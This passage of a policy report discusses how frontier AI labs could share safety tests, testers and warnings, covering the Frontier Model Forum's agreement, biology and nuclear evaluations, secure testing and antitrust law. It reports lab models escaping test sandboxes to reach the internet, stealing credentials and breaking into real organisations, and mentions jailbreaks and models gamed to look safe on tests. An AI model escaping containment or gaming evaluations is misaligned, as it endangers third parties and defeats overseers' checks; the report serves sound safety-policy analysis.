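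A shared pool of testers could also reduce the number of people with access to models that have reduced safeguards. If five labs each employ eight biology specialists, forty people need that access, whereas a shared team of fifteen might be able to do the same tests. The labs would then have fewer people to vet and fewer accounts to protect. But each of the fifteen could reach five labs' models, so a single malicious or careless tester could do more damage. Labs should therefore keep the models on their own computers and give the testers separate accounts that work only during a test.

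Results from the same testers would be easier to compare, especially if the testers used the same methods and spent equal time on each model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But red-teaming depends partly on improvisation, so a pool of testers that fixed its methods too strictly might miss unusual dangers.

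The main technical objection to sharing testers is that labs would also share the testers' blind spots. A mistaken assumption by the shared team would affect every lab's results, and the agreement between those results would make them look more reliable than they are. The 2025 exchange suggests that different teams look for different things. Sharing testers would be particularly harmful if labs used it as a reason to disband their own red teams, because nobody would then check the shared team's work independently.

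The pool would also depend on the labs. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work there, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Such checks are reasonable, but a lab could misuse them to keep out critics. A lab could also threaten a tester's independence by buying it. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. If one lab bought a tester that its competitors relied on, those competitors would have to find another tester quickly or let a rival examine their models.

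Joint funding might make testers less dependent on any one lab. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. With a common fund, a lab that disliked a report couldn't simply stop paying the people who wrote it. It could still refuse them access, unless it had agreed in advance to accept whichever qualified testers the pool assigned.

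Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing. They also suggest consortia when a single organisation lacks the necessary expertise. A consortium would probably work better than a single red team, because its members could share vetting, secure equipment and contracts with the labs while keeping their own methods and publishing their own conclusions.

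The case for a shared pool of testers is strongest in biology, where there are few experts and leaked answers could do serious harm. One member of the consortium could run a specialised test for all the labs, and another could recheck any result that would decide whether a model is safe to release. The case is much weaker for alignment, because nobody yet knows which methods work and the labs benefit from having several teams try different ones.

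## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Labs can also warn each other about dangers without sharing tests or testers. Since March 2025, six labs have had an agreement to do this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund to work on AI safety and security. All four labs whose models attacked real organisations from Irregular's test environment had signed it, so it would have been a natural way to warn the others. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone used it for this.

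### What the agreement covers

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, each employed by a different member company, and revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of safety work and intends to contribute.

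The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information that members can share:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended functioning. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission, including who might be responsible and how they attack.
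- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as hacking, helping to develop biological weapons, or acting autonomously.

The information has to concern dangers unique to frontier AI. Sharing is voluntary, and only member companies take part.

The Forum has published summaries of the agreement but apparently not its text, so outsiders know only roughly how reports pass between companies. In early trials, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at the other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. It has since built a confidential channel, with legal rules meant to protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. It has not said whether every report goes to all six members, how quickly it arrives, or whether the sender can leave out a particular competitor.

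Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, designing safety tests and looking for weaknesses in a company's own systems. This restriction addresses part of the secrecy objection, because a lab that describes a new elicitation method doesn't want a rival to build a better product with it. But the restriction would be hard to enforce, because members may use the information to decide how to train their models, provided the purpose is safety, and an engineer who has learned a useful technique can't easily confine it to one purpose.

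### Tests, results and containment failures

The Forum describes the agreement as covering dangers, not the tests that reveal them. A member with a good hacking test doesn't have to share it. Still, the Forum has used the agreement to develop shared datasets for evaluating how models handle dual-use requests in biology and cybersecurity, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. Separately, the Forum's grant fund has paid for biology tests that several labs can use. The Forum's guidance on biology tests proposes which results to publish, which to show only to trusted experts and which to keep private.

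Test results fit the agreement better. If a lab finds that its new model can carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, it can report that as a capability of concern. The other labs would then know to look for the same ability in their own models.

Containment failures fit the agreement's categories badly. Irregular's open internet connection was a flaw in a contractor's network, whereas the Forum's definition of a vulnerability concerns flaws that compromise a model. The connection wasn't a threat in the Forum's sense either, because nobody was trying to get into a model. Wrong network settings also aren't unique to frontier AI. The break-ins fit better, since hacking and autonomy are both on the Forum's list of worrying capabilities. A lab could have reported that its model had entered a real company's systems and mentioned the open connection as part of the explanation. But a cautious lawyer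 could also have decided that the agreement didn't cover it.

The Forum's reasoning supports including such failures. Its brief of May 12, 2026 distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange meant to prevent harm, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities after a serious incident. The Forum argues that near-misses and other early signs of trouble usually belong in voluntary channels. Two weeks later, OpenAI's agents used the package service to reach the internet, which was the kind of early sign the Forum had in mind. A member warned about it could have checked its own sandboxes, which the permitted uses allow.

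### What members say they have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 lists security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among the things members have exchanged. In May the Forum added that the information had led to concrete improvements at member companies. It did not describe these improvements or say how many reports members had made or which companies had made them. This account does not rule out the possibility that one company supplied nearly all the information and the other five mostly received it.

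The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, wrote in *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that the details of how members implement and use the agreement were unclear. The Forum has since explained which uses are permitted, but it has not published a record that anyone could check.

Some of this secrecy makes sense, because attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks and companies would share less if they expected news coverage of what they shared. But the Forum could publish the number of reports in each category, and how long they took to reach other members, without helping attackers. Even CAISI, which keeps most of its results private, has announced how many evaluations it has completed.

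A dispute over a jailbreak in June 2026 offers some evidence of how well members could assess each other's findings. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on a model from Anthropic, a fellow member. Jailbreaks are the Forum's standard example of a vulnerability. The US government then placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which barred foreign customers from using them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic believed that the jailbreak had prompted the decision, and objected that the technique had found only a few minor, known software flaws. The controls lasted 18 days.

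It is unclear whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. If it did, the exchange did not settle how serious the jailbreak was before the government acted. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had concluded that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks, and it was drafting a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. By then, members had been able to exchange jailbreaks under the agreement for over a year, apparently without a common scale for rating them.

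The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a method that scores a jailbreak on how much ability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, and how easily someone can use it and discover it. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026, and plans to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If they do, a company that receives a report from a rival will have a better idea of how urgently to act. Containment failures could use a similar scale, since they include both a test sandbox with an unused internet connection and a model that has stolen credentials, and only the second needs an immediate response.

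### Distillation and antitrust caution

Antitrust worries have also limited what members discuss. The clearest example concerns distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable, model. Distillation has legitimate uses, but a company can use it to copy much of a rival's model without the safeguards. The Forum's members all stand to lose from such copying, so they have a strong reason to cooperate.

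In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave a more cautious account in testimony to a House subcommittee on June 4. He said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all, according to the transcript in Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026).

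The two accounts are compatible if the three companies were exchanging signs of suspicious activity without planning a joint response. They could, for example, tell each other what a suspicious account looks like without agreeing to cut off the same customers. Bloomberg's headline suggests more than that, but the article describes sharing information for detection. Meserole's sworn testimony is better evidence of whether members had discussed countermeasures than a headline is.

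Meserole had a reason to emphasise the legal obstacles, because in his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export-control law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* goes further and says that fear of antitrust law keeps American companies from working together to stop distillation. Its authors helped shape a bill that would give the companies legal protection, and they acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also prevent cooperation.

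Distillation is not a hazard of testing, but the labs' lawyers would probably make a similar distinction for dangerous tests. A warning that a test environment has an open internet connection resembles the information about suspicious accounts that members reportedly exchange. An agreement to stop all cyber tests until someone closed the connection would be a joint decision about how competitors run their businesses, and lawyers would be much less likely to approve it.

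Legal caution can also delay a simple warning. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly, and slow legal review discourages busy researchers from asking. A containment warning can lose most of its value within days. AISI's incident began a day after Anthropic found its own. The Forum's agreement should speed up warnings, because the lawyers have already settled what members can share. It helps less with containment failures, because they don't clearly fit any of the three categories.

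### What labs owe their rivals

The labs' other commitments don't fill this gap. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of the Forum has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In its framework, a lab identifies the dangers it will test for, the level of ability that calls for more safeguards, and the safeguards themselves. These commitments concern the lab's own models, and none of the core components the Forum lists involves giving a competitor a test, a result or a warning.

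Frameworks are also more widespread than the agreement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with one. Six of them, including xAI, Cohere and Nvidia, are not in the Forum, so they have made public commitments about dangerous capabilities but have no part in the members' exchange.

A lab can also give outside evaluators the access required by the European Union's code of practice and tell its competitors nothing. Incident-reporting rules mainly send information to the authorities, and they may not cover incidents in testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model behind most of that attack, a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

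The Forum's agreement is the only one of these arrangements that exists to pass information between competitors, but sharing is voluntary. A member that finds a flaw in a shared test environment can withhold that information without breaking the agreement.

A duty to report would also have drawbacks. The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to notify regulators, and that very broad reporting rules would make important reports hard to find among trivial ones. Both concerns are reasonable, but they don't rule out a narrow duty to tell other labs when a model under test reaches the internet without permission. Such incidents should be rare enough for people to read every report.

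### The agreement during the 2026 incidents

The dates are the best evidence of whether the agreement helped. OpenAI staff knew of the unauthorised internet access in late May, but Anthropic searched its own records only after OpenAI's public announcement in July. If anyone sent a private warning through the Forum earlier in the summer, it evidently did not lead Anthropic to search. A warning in early June that prompted a search could have exposed the open connection at Irregular almost two months sooner.

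The Forum can't be blamed for all of this delay. The OpenAI leaders responding in early July didn't understand the message board, so OpenAI couldn't yet share lessons from it. After Anthropic found its own break-ins, it publicly encouraged other labs to search their records, but its account doesn't mention warning them through the Forum. OpenAI says it used its blog and the Black Hat conference to share what it had learned. The outside helpers it names are the security company CrowdStrike and the researchers from METR and Redwood.

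In June the Forum released a brief on the security of AI agents, and Meserole summarised it for Congress. He said that models can fail in unpredictable ways, but that fixed controls on the environment where an agent runs can limit the damage. A month later, OpenAI's agents got out through a weak point in their environment. The Forum's *Publications*, a list that runs to July 31, includes nothing specifically about containing models during tests.

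Members may still have shared information in late July and prevented further break-ins, but the channel is confidential, so the public would have no way of knowing. If they did, this would be the agreement's most useful achievement so far.

Even perfect communication among the six members would not have reached some of the organisations that most needed a warning. Irregular controlled the faulty environment and AISI was about to run its own tests with open internet access, but neither belongs to the Forum. Just Security points out that the Forum also has no start-ups or smaller companies as members. A start-up can use the same public benchmarks and contractors as a large lab, but it has fewer people to check the network settings.

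The Forum said in February that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. In May it was still working on that and exploring what it could share with governments. Its caution is understandable for jailbreaks, because every new recipient could leak them. Containment warnings need not be as sensitive, so the Forum could keep jailbreaks within a small group and still send the warnings to every lab and outside tester that runs dangerous tests.

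## Secret tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks

Tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks are harder to share safely than a warning about a network setting, because the tests themselves may contain information an attacker wants. A difficult biology test includes correct answers to questions that few people can answer, and a realistic nuclear test may draw on state secrets.

But these are also the tests that separate labs have the most reason not to repeat. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used panels of experts in biological and chemical defence, a planning exercise with five PhD biologists, automated tests from several outside suppliers, and an early version of the model without its safeguards. A lab that repeats all this has to recruit experts from the same small group. Its red team also produces written attack scenarios that someone has to keep secure.

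Small expert panels also give uncertain results. Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero on a scale from zero to four. If several labs combined their panels, each expert's rating would affect the result less.

Sharing a test makes a leak less likely only if fewer organisations end up holding a copy. Suppose, for illustration, that any organisation holding a sensitive test has a 2% chance of leaking it each year. If five labs each hold their own test, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. If they share one test and each keep a copy, the chance is still about 10%, because there are still five places it can leak from. It falls to 2% only if one organisation holds the only copy. Sharing copies means fewer people have to write dangerous answers, but one leak would spoil the test for all five labs.

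### A biology test supplier for rival labs

SecureBio, the non-profit that tested Astra's biology capabilities, supplies tests to much of the industry. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its work in their model documentation or risk frameworks. SecureBio has published a paper describing its best-known test, which has 322 questions on practical virology. It keeps three other question sets private, covering molecular biology, human pathogens and knowledge that only a handful of leading experts have. SecureBio licenses tests to several frontier labs and also runs tests itself.

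In April 2026, SecureBio spent a week testing two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with OpenAI's biology filters turned off. It used four question sets and two sets of tasks that required software tools, and three of its scientists spent about 22 hours questioning the models. The later version scored 52.0% on the virology test and 64.7% on the human-pathogen test. Both scores were higher than those of any human expert who had taken the tests, although experts often answered only some of the questions.

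SecureBio had given the same questions to other companies' models, but refusals made the results hard to compare. On the human-pathogen test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 refused 35%, while the new model refused almost none. The two older models scored higher on the questions they did answer, but the questions each model answered may not have been equally hard. A fair comparison would require each lab to supply a version that doesn't refuse, and somebody would have to protect all of those versions.

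Using the same questions doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Anthropic runs the virology test on its own systems and recently updated the software that administers it. Under the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new software, their order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the changes meaningful, and both models are far above the expert average of 0.221. But if a software update can reverse the order of two models at one lab, small differences between scores from different labs mean very little.

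A supplier shared by several labs can also give them all the same weak test. Anthropic plans to stop using a SecureBio test of whether models can get past the checks that companies run on DNA orders. It is increasingly concerned that the scores are a poor guide to whether a model's designs would work in a laboratory. Any other lab relying on that test has the same problem and would benefit from hearing Anthropic's reasons.

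### One laboratory study for three developers

Laboratory studies take more work to repeat than any other kind of test. The 2026 study of novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* served several AI labs at once. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the study, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work.

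The researchers randomly divided the 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, into two nearly equal groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request. The people judging their results didn't know who had used AI.

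The AI group was no more likely to complete the core tasks, but a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The study therefore leaves open whether AI helped at all, but makes a very large effect unlikely. Participants often got incorrect technical details from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

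If the three developers had each run a study of this size, 459 people would have practised these skills instead of 153. But participants could switch between the companies' models whenever they liked, so the result doesn't show how much any one model helped, and an unusually helpful model could have gone unnoticed in the average. A better joint design would have a separate group for each company's model and one shared internet-only group. With groups of the same size, that would take a little over 300 people, still far fewer than three separate studies.

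The results were also soon out of date, because they concern the models of mid-2025 and labs had released stronger ones by the time the study came out in February 2026. Question sets are faster to repeat but can give a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which used several of SecureBio's tests, found that access to AI raised the accuracy of novices working only on computers from about 5% to more than 17%. Knowing the right answer is evidently easier than making an experiment work, so a lab that relied only on shared question sets might overestimate how much its model helps a beginner. Since laboratory studies are slow and labs need new ones for new models, there is a good case for paying for them jointly.

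### The US government's classified nuclear tests

An AI lab can't build a realistic test of nuclear weapons knowledge by itself, because much of the relevant information is classified. In April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, began testing whether they could get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same way. Anthropic believed the tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company did not publish the findings, but said it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

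Anthropic later offered other labs one part of this work, a safeguard that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the company and the NNSA built this classifier. After a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic used the list to build the classifier.

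The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*, Anthropic generated more than 300 prompts and ran the classifier on them. The NNSA then checked its labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as harmless, as Axios notes in *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

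Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. It did not offer to share the NNSA's questions or what the specialists had learned about Claude. It is unclear whether any other developer has used the approach. Five months after Anthropic's announcement, the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) still listed shared nuclear tests as possible future work.

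The Forum hopes to design tests for nuclear risks without classified information. After workshops with nuclear security experts, it proposed focusing on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian nuclear facilities. An attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, so a test could measure whether a model helps someone get past a facility's physical and computer security. Labs could share such a test more easily, but they would still need some realistic information about how facilities protect themselves, and much of that is sensitive too. Governments would continue to handle tests of weapon design.

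Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, thinks the classifier is security theatre. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan to keep its AI from building a nuclear weapon*, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for a classifier to protect. This is a good reason not to expect a model to recite secrets, but it is a weaker argument against a model piecing together scattered public facts, one of the abilities that worried the Forum's experts. The NNSA's findings might settle this, but outsiders can't see them.

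The partnership has also become uncertain. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reports that the Department of Energy then began reviewing all its contracts with the company. Neither side appears to have said since whether the nuclear tests continue. The NNSA would be harder to replace than a biology contractor, because no private company could take over its role.

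### Why a lab might refuse to share

The secrecy objection starts from the permanence of leaks, since the answers to a test on dangerous pathogens stay useful to anyone who has copied them. Each lab that receives a test adds employees, contractors and computers that an attacker could target, and the attacker only has to get into the least protected of them. A lab with excellent security therefore makes its test less safe by sending a copy to a lab with ordinary security, even if both labs mean well.

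Sharing tests can also expose trade secrets. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 gave chemistry testers more help when they had more expertise and put more work into elicitation. A rival that received Anthropic's questions without its elicitation methods might get a low score and wrongly conclude that its own model was safe. If Anthropic shared the methods too, it could give away know-how that also improves ordinary products.

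Finally, the questions could end up in training data. A model might then remember the answers, and its score would no longer show how it handles new problems. If the material included dangerous reference answers, training would also teach the model what the lab was trying to keep out of it. A lab could also train a model to refuse the questions on a known test, which would make it look safer than it is. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda that more than 100 researchers and officials discussed, advises keeping test materials secure partly so that developers can't game them.

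Even well-meant safety work could have this effect. SecureBio sells tests to developers and also gives them lists of dangerous topics to filter out of training data. If a list followed the test questions too closely, a model could do badly on the test and still be dangerous on topics that neither the list nor the test covers.

These are strong reasons not to hand out copies of a test, but weaker reasons to keep results secret. They hardly apply when a lab can learn how its model did without receiving the answers.

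### Three tiers of disclosure

One approach is to decide in advance who may see what. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information from a biology test into three tiers.

| Tier | Who may see it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the general method, one harmless sample question, the main findings and the study's limitations |
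| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers and key suppliers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods and results, and an outline of how testers enhanced the model |
| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where relevant, security agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets |

Other labs are in the middle tier, so they could learn how a rival ran a test and what the results were. But a private test set belongs in the private tier, so by default labs would not exchange the tests themselves. An exception in a footnote would let evaluators share private sets through a trusted network such as the Forum.

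The experts the Forum consulted disagreed most about elicitation. Many thought testers should publish how they enhanced a model, so that others could reproduce the result. Others worried that this could help people misuse models. The Forum's compromise is to publish rough information, such as the number of hours spent, and to keep the details within trusted networks. That would give another lab some idea of whether its own testers had tried hard enough.

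The tiers can also depend on the test result. If a test suggests a model lacks a dangerous ability, some experts want more openness so that outsiders can check the claim. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the researchers may publish little more than the overall level of risk. A lab can share a specific weakness more widely after fixing it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A year is too long to help anyone testing the current generation of models, so disclosing the weakness soon after a fix matters much more.

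This scheme answers the part of the objection that assumes labs must share everything or nothing. It doesn't make a recipient's computers more secure, and a lab still can't tell whether a rival has used a detailed method to improve its products. The guidance is voluntary and preliminary. The Frontier Model Forum's publications list includes no revised version since March 2025, although models have become much better at biology since then.

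### A trusted holder who runs the test

A lab can avoid receiving a test if somebody else keeps it, runs it and reports the result. SecureBio came close to this in its week with GPT-5.5, when OpenAI supplied the models and SecureBio marked their answers. SecureBio can keep the answer key under this arrangement, but the questions have to reach the model. If the model runs on the lab's computers, the lab could record the questions, so the test's holder needs a promise that the lab won't keep them or train on them.

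Anthropic divided the work differently with Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. For Claude Mythos 5, Dyno provided two tests on predicting how biological sequences behave, one of which also involved designing new sequences. Anthropic ran the model itself. For the design test, Anthropic sent the model's work to Dyno, which marked it by the same standard it had used for 57 human participants. In the other test, the model received 1,000 unpublished sequences and submitted its predictions to Dyno's system once. Allowing only one submission prevents a lab from gradually working out the answers from repeated scores.

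Dyno didn't need to hold Anthropic's model, and Anthropic didn't need the answers to the prediction test. Because the data are unpublished, Anthropic is confident that the model hadn't seen them in training. This arrangement answers much of the secrecy objection, at least for this kind of test. But the sequences in the prediction test come from a harmless type of virus used in gene therapy, and software can check the predictions. By contrast, an expert has to read a plan for an attack to judge it, so the holder of such a test would accumulate dangerous material from every lab it served.

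A single holder reduces the risk in the earlier calculation only if its security is good. Keeping one copy of the answers leaves thieves only one place to attack, but gives them more reason to attack it. In the example of five labs, the advantage would disappear if the holder's chance of a leak rose from 2% to 10%. That could happen if the holder were a small non-profit that couldn't match the security of a company like Google, so labs that rely on a holder should probably help pay for its protection.

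A lab that sees only a score also has trouble telling whether the test is any good. Anthropic could criticise the marking of the DNA-order test because it had run the test and studied the results. It could not have done this if the test's holder had given it only a score. Independent experts could inspect the test on the labs' behalf, and only a few more people would then have seen it.

The holder's results also depend on the access and time a lab gives it. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filters turned off, but the model still refused many protein-design tasks, which made those results hard to interpret. Sometimes it declined to help and then supplied part of the solution. SecureBio also didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards. It could have learned more with a helpful-only version and more than a week, but it would also have had access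 to a more dangerous model.

### Hiding the test and the model from each other

In principle, computers could reduce the need for trust. *The Singapore Consensus* lists among its research areas secure testing infrastructure that would allow thorough tests while protecting intellectual property and preventing theft of the model.

One approach uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The lab sends in its encrypted model, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions and answers. Before either side releases its key, the hardware gives both a signed record of which program is running. The program then decrypts the model and the test, marks the model's answers, and outputs only the score. If everything works, the lab never sees the questions and the tester never gets the model.

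An enclave would suit a set of short biology questions that software can mark, and it could run without an internet connection. It would also keep the questions out of the lab's training data. But both sides would have to trust the hardware and inspect the program for ways to smuggle information out. The tester would also need proof that the model in the enclave was the one the lab planned to release, not a tamer version. And without access to the transcripts, nobody could notice that the model cheated, that it refused half the questions or that a reference answer was wrong. The program could release a count of refusals, or a few transcripts to an agreed reviewer, but this would reduce secrecy.

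None of the three examples used such a system. The NNSA and Anthropic came closest, since the NNSA could check Anthropic's classifier without either side giving up its secrets, but they used artificial conversations instead of special hardware. Tests on artificial conversations can miss errors that appear in real use. The classifier raised no false alarms on the artificial prompts, but when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it flagged real conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second system that examined several flagged conversations together. Anthropic could do this because it had access to the real conversations, which the NNSA did not.

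Hidden testing also does little for the most expensive kinds of test. A red team has to read the model's answers to decide what to ask next, and the participants in a laboratory study have to use the model for weeks. Labs can reduce duplication of these tests only by letting a shared group of people see both the dangerous questions and the models' answers.

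## The US bill to protect safety cooperation from antitrust law

Even if labs find a safe way to share their tests, US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. A lab's lawyers may advise against a joint test because they aren't sure it is legal. In July 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill to protect this kind of cooperation. Labs can probably already share tests, environments and warnings legally, so the bill would make more difference to agreements between labs not to run a test.

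### Agreements between competitors

The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts usually apply one of two standards to an agreement between competitors. Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without considering any justification. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output normally fall into this group. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

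The ban on limiting output causes the most trouble for AI safety. Labs that agreed to hold back their models would be limiting output, even if they cared only about safety. But section 1 applies only to agreements, so a lab that decides on its own to delay a model doesn't violate it, even if a competitor independently does the same. A lab should also be free to publish a test, or to announce that its model escaped from one, since it isn't asking its competitors to agree to anything.

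The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce antitrust law, but state attorneys general can also sue, and private plaintiffs bring most cases. A private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the actual damages. A lab's lawyers therefore have to consider how a customer or a state might challenge an agreement, even if the federal government approves of it.

### Why public safety is a weak defence

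The Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* suggests that a court wouldn't excuse an agreement between labs because it helps prevent a disaster. An association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so an industry couldn't defend itself by arguing that competition was too dangerous.

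Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks a court might treat frontier AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and most of it would fall on people who never dealt with the labs. But he doubts a lab's lawyers would want to spend years in court to find out.

The engineers' case is a bigger problem for a joint pause than for shared tests. The engineers had restricted competition and were trying to justify it. Labs that share a set of test questions can still compete on everything they sell. They can also point to benefits that courts accept, such as lower costs and better products. They would need the safety defence mainly if they agreed to stop doing something.

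### The withdrawn guidelines

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines for companies on collaboration between competitors. According to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), the guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse a joint project and described "safety zones" for projects that were unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

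One of the agencies' reasons was that the guidelines didn't deal with fast-changing technologies such as AI, but the agencies didn't replace them. In February 2026 they opened a public inquiry into possible new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, responded by asking for a safe harbour for AI safety and security work, meaning a rule that protects specified cooperation from antitrust liability. It cited a former FTC general counsel's advice on what such a rule should not protect, including bare agreements on price or output and rules that exclude other companies without a technical or investment-based reason. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December 2026.

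A lab can also ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a particular plan. Just Security objects that an answer often takes months. That delay would make an opinion useless for an urgent warning about a test environment, but it would matter less for a shared environment, which the labs would need months to plan and build anyway.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once had similar worries about cybersecurity, and some hesitated to tell competitors about attacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that antitrust law didn't prevent legitimate sharing of this kind. Congress went further in December 2015 by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which companies don't break antitrust law by exchanging certain information about cyber threats or helping each other respond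 to them.

Just Security thinks the 2015 act made the law much clearer but may have changed little about what was legal. The 2014 statement stayed in effect after the general guidelines were withdrawn, but the Competitive Enterprise Institute considers the statement too narrow for AI. It focuses on technical details such as the internet addresses attackers use, and doesn't adequately cover flaws such as jailbreaks.

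The 2015 act may already cover some warnings about dangerous tests. OpenAI's agents escaped by exploiting unknown flaws in a piece of software, and telling other companies about such flaws is ordinary cybersecurity work. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act covers other safety research too, but would prefer Congress to make that explicit. For example, a lab would have more trouble using the act to share evidence that its model ignores signs that a target is real.

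### What the bill would protect

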